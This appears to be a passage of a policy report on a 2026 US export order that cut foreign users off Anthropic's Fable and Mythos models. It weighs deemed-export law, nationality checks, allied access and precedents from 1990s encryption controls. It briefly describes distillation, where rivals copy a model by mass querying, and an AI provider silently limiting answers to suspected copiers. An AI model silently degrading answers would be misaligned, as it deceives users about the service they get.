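The letter covered both shipments abroad and deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code to foreign persons inside the United States. The regulations treat a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so a French engineer with a green card could have kept using Mythos if Anthropic had been able to identify her, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not have.

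Commerce has difficulty applying the word "release" to hosted models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that the government might control: a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself, and a foreign employee who handles them probably receives a release. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so it is less clear that they receive a release.

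BIS had long held that using software remotely on someone else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It took this position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies rely on widely. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Even giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, so the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to count as a release.

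Commerce's best argument is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If access to a model lets a rival copy its abilities, that access looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, given how the rules treat object code. The analogy to object code isn't perfect, since distillation can run automatically at a scale that reverse engineering could not match when BIS wrote its rules. But a court would probably want BIS to change those rules openly before punishing a company under the new reading.

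Commerce could argue instead that each answer is an export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they do not require a human author. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which models from four leading American developers answered straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled, although the testers built nothing to check whether it was accurate. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But it justifies much less than the June letter ordered. A working exploit might be controlled technology, but a contract summary is not, and the letter restricted the models for all uses.

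The geographical reach was also a problem, because the rule on military intelligence users concerns a list of countries that includes China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it controls an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He may be right about the letter, but that does not settle whether Commerce could skip the steps attached to the emerging-technology power.

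A different statute might not have helped. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them exempts informational materials, and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would address the problem more directly by giving BIS authority over remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that authority. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Fable with employees in Canada, raised the same question in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, when it asked the court to strike down Commerce's order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

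### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said it shut out Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Location is particularly unhelpful when the rule covers foreigners living in California and exempts Americans living in Paris.

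Anthropic also could not see who many of its users were, because businesses build models into their own products through a programming interface, and the provider sees only the requests their software sends. Suppose a hospital in Ohio buys a scheduling tool whose maker sends queries to Fable. A nurse on a work visa who uses the tool is a foreign person, but only the hospital knows her immigration status, and it may not know which model the tool uses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that compliance could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes data to a restricted model.

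A working check would require individual users to show a passport or residence document and then use a personal login. Business customers would have to certify which employees were eligible, replace shared credentials with named accounts and stop other programs from passing requests through. Cloud companies that resell the model would need the same terms in their contracts. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to start by identifying which staff and systems could reach the models, including through automatic updates and fallback settings, and to keep records of when they cut access. A consumer service could not do all this in an evening, though a small group of business partners could perhaps do it in weeks.

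Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so even a check that classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly would get 100,000 wrong in every 100 million. Users who wanted access would also have a reason to lie. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, as Just Security notes, so a provider that believed a false document could still face a penalty. Cutting off all users is therefore the safest response to a sudden order, unless officials protect companies that make reasonable checks.

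Employees are easier to sort, because their employer already holds their work papers. Universities and defence contractors use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, usage logs, and restrictions on computers and rooms. The rule could still do an AI company serious harm. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories as high as 70 per cent. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover, so the paper overstates the effect when it concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. But losing even a quarter of a safety team when it has to repair a safeguard would be a serious problem.

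The second letter avoided most of these difficulties by approving organisations along with their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to check only whether a customer was on the list. Officials had accepted that a trusted employer could take responsibility for its staff, which is much easier to enforce than a condition based on each user's nationality.

### What encryption licensing did differently

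Encryption licences also named a recipient, which worked tolerably when the buyer was a foreign bank or ministry. Officials reviewed the sale beforehand, so if the State Department took months, the exporter could lose the order, but no foreign customer lost a product already in use. In June 2026 the delay came after delivery, and it interrupted customers who had built Fable into their work during its three days on the market.

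Anthropic's case took 18 days, less time than the old system allowed. The State Department had no deadline, and after 1996 Commerce had 90 days to resolve an encryption application or refer it to the president. But Anthropic was one of the world's most valuable private companies, its engineers met officials almost daily, and a cabinet secretary handled the case. A small developer that received the same letter would probably wait longer.

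When encryption moved from the State Department's arms list to Commerce in December 1996, exporters did not get all the protections they had hoped for, because Commerce did not have to consider foreign availability. Anthropic dealt with Commerce from the beginning and got even fewer. The June letter explained how to apply for a licence, but it described no evidence and gave no test for lifting the restriction. It also did not address foreign availability, although Anthropic's central argument was that a Chinese model could do the same thing. The drafter of a new restriction should therefore focus more on the duties that come with the legal instrument than on which department administers it.

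The Justice Department's vote on encryption exports after 1996 gave law enforcement another chance to block them. A letter that needs no other agency's agreement is easier to lift as well as to issue, and Lutnick reversed himself within three weeks.

### A private letter or a published rule

Speed is the main argument for the letter. Officials believed that hostile intelligence services might soon have an attack tool, and drafting a general rule would have taken far longer than a day. Governments spent eight years on controls for intrusion software, which shows how badly a slower process can go. A private letter can also, in principle, keep the details of a vulnerability from people who might exploit it. But Axios reported the June letter the same evening and Bloomberg published it four days later, so the public soon knew about the restriction but not the reasons for it.

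A rule can still be published quickly. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule on chips in foreign data centres. It took effect on the day of publication, and the bureau invited comments for 60 days. Data centres already serving the companies concerned had 90 days to obtain a licence. Drafting takes most of the time, and officials can do it in advance. If they had prepared a similar rule for models before June, they could have restricted new foreign customers at once and given existing ones time to adjust.

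It is harder to be fair when the government restricts models by sending letters to individual companies. An administration official told Axios that no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. If true, that is a legitimate reason to write to only one company. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had then blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite, and Amazon's warning is enough to explain its alarm. A published test that applied to every developer would have protected Anthropic from possible retaliation and Commerce from being suspected of it.

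The letter also left other developers unsure of the rules. Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the executive order's review process now know the bureau can restrict their models, according to S&P Global. The threat probably works, partly because companies that don't know what is restricted will be more careful. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". But cautious companies will also hold back products that officials never meant to restrict, and a company willing to take risks can claim that nobody told it the rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy is now made through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant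 more national security.

Officials could still act quickly and avoid most of these drawbacks by making the letter temporary. It could expire after 30 days unless the department published a rule or at least the test that the company had failed. Rozenshtein would go further and have Congress set standards and a process for any licensing of frontier models. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

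### The position in December 2026

Nobody needs a licence under the June letters any more. In November, BIS also formally rescinded the January 2025 rule, including its control on model weights, which the administration had never enforced. That rule was the only published American export control written for AI models. However, the government has not given up the power it claimed in June, and because is-informed letters are private, outsiders cannot be sure that no other developer has received one.

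The executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary 30-day review, remains the official route. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported at the time. Sacks had secured the voluntary design because he feared that licensing would favour the largest companies. In September the White House had still not published the review framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even so, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described places in the "trusted partner" programme, whose members get new models before the public, as highly sought after.

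Accounts differ on how voluntary the process is. On the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and said such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now deciding which companies could have the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House gives no approvals for private companies' releases. Both statements can be literally true if officials only make requests and companies comply because of what happened in June. In that case, neither a company nor a customer left off the list has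 a government decision to challenge.

On 29 September the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A definition in federal law could matter more than the new name, which restricts nothing by itself, because future export rules may adopt the definition. The November chip rule already uses the new term.

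That chip rule took a more conventional legal path than the June letter. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful American chips in other countries, which is also a problem of remote access. It required a licence to send the chips to a data centre, and for any later transfer there, if the centre supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a data centre can investigate its corporate clients without checking any individual's nationality. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Chips at least have to cross a border, but a hosted model stays on its provider's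 servers, so there is no shipment to license. A drafter must either ask Congress for authority over remote use or rely on the disputed legal reading used in June.

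## Deciding which allies get access

The June 2026 order needed no list of friendly countries because it shut out all foreigners. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* notes that it covered even citizens of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intercepted communications with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. A restriction meant to last needs a list of friendly countries because some foreign defenders maintain software that Americans depend on.

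### Where to draw the line

If officials keep a model inside the United States, they have fewer users to vet, but they leave Americans exposed to flaws in foreign companies' systems and products. Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, and Samsung, the South Korean maker of phones and memory chips, were among the new Mythos users in June, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. If an attacker can search Swift's code with a similar model and Swift cannot, American banks share any resulting loss. A total ban on foreign access is easiest to defend for a few weeks while the government repairs its own systems, as one US official wanted in June.

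Officials could admit only the Five Eyes governments, which have pooled intercepts since the 1940s and follow common rules for handling secrets. They would probably guard the model better than most other governments. This option would suit a model that governments want mainly for spying, but it is a poor choice for defence because it leaves out 29 of NATO's 32 members, including Germany, France and Poland, whose forces exchange data with American forces every day.

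Giving access to more allied governments would help those countries' cyber agencies and armies. But private companies run most power grids, banks and telephone networks, and other private companies write the software. A national agency could scan their code, but many would refuse to hand it over. The agency would also become a bottleneck. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the company reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that checking, disclosing and patching them now took longer than finding them. The people who maintain the software have to do that work.

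Officials could therefore admit private operators too, but every added user is another account for an intruder to steal. If each organisation independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year among 50 organisations is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 per cent. With 200 organisations it is 18 per cent, and with 5,000 it is more than 99 per cent. The provider of a hosted model can close a stolen account, so a breach need not be permanent. Still, protecting the most people would require admitting far more users than officials could vet closely. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

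Even this circle leaves out people in countries with no alliance with the United States. A power company in Kenya or Brazil runs much the same software as one in Texas. Volunteers maintain many of the free programs used in commercial products, and some live in countries that no list of allies would include.

### How allies bargained over encryption

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargoes through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Without a binding treaty, they kept common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item there. The United States could therefore veto its allies' most sensitive sales to the Soviet bloc,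 but not their sales to each other.

In 1991 COCOM's members freed mass-market and public-domain software, including encryption programs, from their common controls. The United States kept its own stricter rules, so an American company needed a licence to sell a program that a German company could ship freely. COCOM closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's exports. American officials could no longer block an ally's sale, so they had to persuade the ally to refuse it.

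US officials mostly tried to persuade allies to adopt key recovery, which meant building a spare key for the authorities into encryption products. Foreign customers would buy elsewhere if only American products contained a spare key, so the officials wanted every industrial country to require one, leaving no seller at a disadvantage. In November 1996 President Clinton made David Aaron his special envoy for cryptography. Aaron was also the US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies.

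The other governments had different interests in controlling encryption. Britain's interception agency worked so closely with the NSA that it benefited from weak encryption almost as directly as the NSA did, and in 1997 British officials proposed licensing companies to hold customers' keys. France had long treated encryption as a weapon and required permission to use it even at home. A 1996 French law relied on approved key holders, which suited the French police as long as the keys stayed in France. Germany's interior minister wanted limits on encryption, while its economics ministry worried that foreign spies might steal exporters' designs. Japanese electronics companies hoped to sell encryption, and Japan had little reason to let Americans read it.

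The OECD adopted its guidelines on cryptography policy in March 1997. Their eight principles included users' free choice of methods and the protection of privacy. The guidelines provided only that national policies "may allow" access for the authorities, and that such policies must respect the other principles as far as possible. Governments that wanted key recovery and governments that opposed it could both cite this text. In October the European Commission argued that criminals could easily evade key recovery schemes and that the schemes might hinder electronic commerce.

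Aaron had more success at Wassenaar. On 3 December 1998 its members agreed to lift export controls on encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, or up to 64 bits for mass-market products. COCOM's 1991 decision had left mass-market software uncontrolled at any key length in most countries, so the new limit tightened the rules for Germany and loosened them for the United States. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit one, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES machine would have needed a little over three years on average to find one, instead of 4.5 days. An agency with a thousand such machines would have needed about a day.

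Both sides could claim success. Aaron had won a common limit, which American companies wanted because it restrained their foreign competitors, and German officials had prevented any special treatment for products with key recovery. But the limit was weaker than it looked, because each government still wrote its own rules and decided its own licences, and programs in the public domain stayed free of controls. The mass-market limit would also lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it, and the members let it lapse in December 2000.

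By then the two largest continental allies had changed their domestic policy. In January 1999 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that people in France could use keys of up to 128 bits without permission, citing the growth of electronic spying. A 1998 report for the European Parliament had described Echelon, a Five Eyes system for intercepting international communications, including Europe's. In June 1999 the German cabinet declared that it would not restrict encryption at home and would encourage German companies to make it. Later that year the government helped fund GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program that anyone in the world could download.

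Allies agreed to a joint limit only where they had to give up little, and they dropped their own limits once they saw the United States as a possible eavesdropper. Some of the resentment came from the intelligence alliance's small membership. Officials in Paris and Berlin could reasonably ask why they should leave their companies' messages readable to an alliance that excluded them.

The United States also set different rules for foreign buyers of its encryption, depending on their country and type of organisation. Exports to Canada generally needed no licence. In 1998 the administration allowed sales of encryption of any key length to banks in about 45 countries, then added insurers and health organisations. In October 2000, soon after the European Union had created a similar licence-free zone, it let companies sell to any customer, including governments, in the EU and eight other friendly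 countries. Governments got access later because the NSA most wanted to read their messages. An AI restriction would probably give allied governments access first, since a ministry is easier to vet than thousands of foreign companies.

### Crypto AG and covert control

While officials argued in public over key recovery, the United States already had much of the access it wanted through its secret ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The NSA helped rig the machines so that it could decode their messages quickly. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the operation in February 2020, using a classified CIA history.

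Like export officials, the owners had to decide which allies received secure machines. German officers were surprised by how few allies the Americans wanted to spare. The targets included Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members by the end of the operation. The Soviet Union and China never trusted the company and did not buy its machines. So the method worked best against countries that had no reason to suspect Switzerland, including some allies.

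The CIA and the German intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG and used its machines to read other governments' messages for decades. In the 1980s, the machines supplied about 40 per cent of the foreign-government messages that the NSA decoded. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know who owned the company, and held him for nine months. After he made his suspicions public, several governments cancelled or suspended orders, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND had left the partnership in the early 1990s, partly because it feared exposure. The CIA stayed until the company's assets were sold in 2018.

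Crypto AG shows that customers do not always leave a supplier they distrust, especially when they have few alternatives. It also gave later buyers a concrete reason to doubt American suppliers' assurances, as did Swedish officials' discovery in 1997 that their Lotus Notes software gave the NSA part of each key. Users of Mythos know who runs it, but they cannot inspect it either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. The limits were meant to protect the model and had nothing to do with spying, but an allied government would have had trouble telling that from outside.

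Using such a model also reveals a great deal about the defender. A bank that has Mythos scan its code sends the code to an American company and receives a list of the bank's own unpatched weaknesses. Anthropic is preparing a system that keeps prompts and answers on the customer's infrastructure while automated monitoring runs on them, according to its Mythos product page. For a foreign ministry that remembers Crypto AG, that arrangement could matter as much as the licence.

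### Sorting friends into tiers

The January 2025 rule on chips and model weights was the most detailed American attempt to rank countries for access to AI. It sorted the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

| Group | Members | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits | No licence for companies with headquarters there, on security conditions |
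| Middle group | About 150 countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India | A national cap of about 50,000 leading Nvidia chips or their equivalent for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres | Licence required |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | Licence required, normally refused | Licence required, normally refused |

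The rule divided existing alliances. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members fell into the middle group, including all three Baltic states, Poland, Portugal and Greece. So did 17 of the EU's 27 members. A German company could receive weights that a Polish one could not, although both countries belong to the EU single market and NATO. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

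The drafters divided the countries this way because they feared that chips and weights would reach China through countries with weaker export controls, and they had more confidence in the close partners' enforcement. But a country's record of enforcing export controls is a poor guide to how much help its defenders need. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks widely attributed to Russia in 2007, was in the middle group, while Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was among the close partners.

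A country can also change groups for reasons that have little to do with any particular model. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the United Arab Emirates a more favourable position on its permanent country lists, with access to licence exceptions that most of America's close allies already had. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this a significant easing, though its practical benefits may be limited for some companies. A drafter saves time by referring to such lists instead of writing a new one, but any later diplomatic bargain that changes the lists can then also change who gets access to the models.

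### Who received Mythos, and when

Anthropic itself chose who first got access to Mythos. On 7 April it named eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the model in April, was for some weeks the only known user outside the United States, the Financial Times reports. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access, or at least for briefings on the flaws it found. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, listed 14 countries in the June expansion: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic put the number above 15 but declined to confirm the list, IDM,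 an Australian trade publication, reported.

Twelve of the 14 had been close partners under the 2025 rule, and only India and Switzerland came from the middle group. No country in central or eastern Europe appeared on the list, though a few names may be missing. Anthropic used a different criterion from the rule's, choosing organisations whose software could cause catastrophic harm if attacked. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large suppliers wherever they are, but most are in rich countries, and it does little for a small state whose power grid matters to few people abroad.

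Canada's government also gained access in early June, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight* (Rieger, 2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join too. Then the 12 June order took Mythos 5 away from everyone. Some early users kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The two companies that confirmed they still had access, Dragos and Cisco, are American.

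ENISA had the longest wait. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to work out terms, and Anthropic made its offer days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described ENISA as one of the users the order cut off. The Commission's account makes it more likely that the agency had never had access. On 1 July it told MLex, a regulatory news service, that Anthropic's invitation had not yet turned into "effective access". ENISA received Mythos 5 in September and began testing it, three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*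 (2026).

ENISA got Mythos 5 after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, so the agency started a version behind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been first among foreign users in April, did not test the new version before release, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra. Neither gap resulted from an export order, since the licence requirement had ended on 30 June. Even a government approved as an ally can depend on a company's release schedule, so an access agreement would have to cover a model's successors too.

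### The allies' complaints

Two days after the June order, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also saw the episode as a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to run essential technology without foreign permission (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson in milder terms, telling reporters that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be at fault if it did not diversify (Bloomberg, 2026, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*).

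Britain asked for an exemption. It had more reason than most to expect one, since it belongs to the Five Eyes and its evaluators had helped establish what Mythos could do. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, citing the *Telegraph*, quotes a source who said there was "zero chance" of one. Officials indicated that any reversal was more likely to apply to the whole world. What happened was worse for allies than either an exemption or a worldwide reversal, because more than 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June while close allies waited with everyone else.

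French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, a French developer and Europe's main competitor to the American laboratories. The licence requirement had ended by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European allies as still frustrated by repeated American changes of course, and as asking for access while building their own defence AI. Stanciuc expected the official agenda to barely mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued for speed, saying that allies could have any capability that adversaries had if they moved first.

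The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with the harsher European reading. He thinks the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The evidence supports him on intent, since the order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, and American customers lost service. But a hospital that loses its security tools has the same problem whatever the motive. Allies also learned from the order how much weight officials gave their interests when making a decision within a few hours.

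### Whether allies build or buy elsewhere

Critics of the June order argue that allies will develop their own models or buy from other countries if one government can revoke their access. Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. European governments worried that the Americans could degrade or withdraw the signal in a crisis. In March 2002 they approved Galileo, their own civilian-run system, although the US deputy defence secretary had objected in a letter to NATO allies a few months earlier.

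Galileo partly supports the critics' argument. The allies did build a substitute, even though the United States had stopped degrading the signal almost two years before they committed to the project and had never cut them off. But Galileo began service only in December 2016, eight years later than planned, and cost about €10 billion. It also works alongside GPS rather than replacing it. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, and the EU moved its encrypted government signal away from the American military one, so that each side could jam the other's without losing its own. Phones now use both systems, so the United States kept its users even though Europe has a backup.

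After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission barred British companies from security-sensitive work on the encrypted signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. The British government announced a rival system, spent tens of millions of pounds studying it, and dropped the plan in 2020. A country excluded by its allies may want to build its own technology but find it too expensive.

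Frontier AI is harder to copy than a satellite system. A satellite signal that was useful in 2002 was still useful in 2016, so Galileo's engineers had a fixed target. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, catching up would cost 8 to 43 times as much after three years. They also report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems, and conclude that only a handful of states could expect to train models at the leaders' pace. A country that moved more slowly might still produce a model good enough to find most flaws in its own software, which is what its defenders need.

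They recommend instead that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers inside their own borders, keep open-weight models as a reserve, pool resources with neighbours, and continue training specialists and fixing basic weaknesses. The reserve may well have to be Chinese, since Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. An American restriction could therefore leave an ally's power grid relying on a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, a kind of dependence the United States has spent years trying to prevent.

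So far, the evidence that allies are leaving is mostly talk and plans. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes an EU package that would reduce dependence on the United States with methods once proposed against the Chinese company Huawei. Brussels was already worried about suddenly losing services, and the June order reinforced that worry. Meanwhile, the Commission spent the summer seeking more access to Mythos. A government can do both, buying the best tool available while funding a weaker substitute. Allies will probably develop alternatives without leaving, at least while American models are clearly better. If the gap closes, the preparations they make now will make it easier to switch.

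### Sharing as a tie between allies

The opposite argument is that sharing a powerful tool keeps allies close. An ally that builds its defences around American models trains its staff on them, connects its systems to them and comes to rely on American updates. It then has a reason to help protect the models from theft and to apply similar controls to third countries. COCOM partly worked this way, because a 1951 American law threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. In the same decade the United States supplied its NATO partners with the KL-7, a cipher machine that gave their forces strong encryption for secret messages while the NSA kept control of the design.

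The Trump administration has adopted this argument too. In its AI action plan, it calls for turning America's lead into an "enduring global alliance". Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* contrasts that goal with the June order. It compares the embargo with the American handling of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and argues that both treated allies as adversaries. The Council on Foreign Relations wants foreign partners to adopt American AI, but says they will not do so if the government keeps restricting access without warning.

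Both arguments can be right about different terms of access. The KL-7 tied allies together because they could expect it to keep working. Access that could end in an evening encourages allies to prepare for losing it. To keep the benefits of sharing, the rules could promise existing allied users notice before ending their access, keep them connected while officials investigate a new risk, and give them later versions by default. Officials would be somewhat slower to act in an emergency, but they could reserve the right to cut off a particular user at once for misuse without cutting off that user's whole country.

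### The position in late 2026

Since October, Anthropic has managed foreign access mainly by verifying individual organisations. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program has three levels, and security teams apply for the one that fits their work. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized Access level. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. The program therefore reaches some people whom a list of allied governments would miss. But applicants abroad still cannot appeal if Anthropic refuses them, and they have no protection if the Commerce Department sends another letter.

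Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November. Britain will seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China and Russia, so the compact's membership would be closer to Wassenaar's broad membership than to COCOM's circle of allies.

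Independent checks could help Britain, whose institute needs early access to models to test them. Disclosure of incidents might give allies some warning before the next emergency order. But the compact's four subjects do not include a right to use a model, and the OECD guidelines of 1997 show how easily governments with different interests can agree on principles and still do what they had planned. Britain's problem in June was that American officials could withdraw a model from its banks and evaluators without notice. An agreement among a few allies on notice and continued service would deal with that directly, and Britain could negotiate one without Chinese or Russian consent.

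## Releasing a weaker version to everyone else

A government that blocks exports of the strong version of a product to most of the world can still let companies sell a weaker version there. The companies keep some of their foreign customers, and the capability the government wants to restrict stays out of those countries. American software companies did this with encryption for most of the 1990s. Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos on a similar principle, but sorts customers by their work rather than their country.

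### Export-grade browsers

In the early 1990s Netscape designed SSL, the predecessor of today's TLS, to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. Americans could have 128-bit keys, while most foreigners got 40-bit ones. US export rules also limited RSA, the public-key method that the browser and website used to agree on a key, to 512 bits, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering.

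A website had to serve both kinds of browser, so Netscape's designers made the browser and server negotiate. The browser sends a list of the combinations of algorithms it supports, called cipher suites, and the server picks the best one that it also supports. American sites kept the weak export suites switched on for foreign visitors. When a customer in Paris bought something from a shop in Chicago, the order travelled with 40-bit protection, so the export rule weakened security for the American shop too.

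Banks needed stronger encryption than that, so officials made an exception for financial transactions. Browser makers then built Server-Gated Cryptography, which Netscape called International Step-Up. The exported browser contained the 128-bit algorithms but did not offer them at the start of a connection. When a customer connected to an approved bank, the bank's server sent its certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. If one of a few recognised authorities had marked the certificate for this purpose, the browser negotiated again and offered the 128-bit algorithms.

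The scheme vetted banks but not their customers, so a shopkeeper in Madrid could use full-strength encryption to check her account but only 40-bit encryption on most other sites. Foreigners therefore already had the strong code on their own computers, and a check in the program restricted when it could be used. Officials extended the exception to online merchants in 1999, and the January 2000 reform made the exception unnecessary. Certificate authorities still sold the special certificates, often at a premium, to sites whose visitors used old browsers, which gave those visitors one less reason to replace browsers that had other security flaws.

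### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

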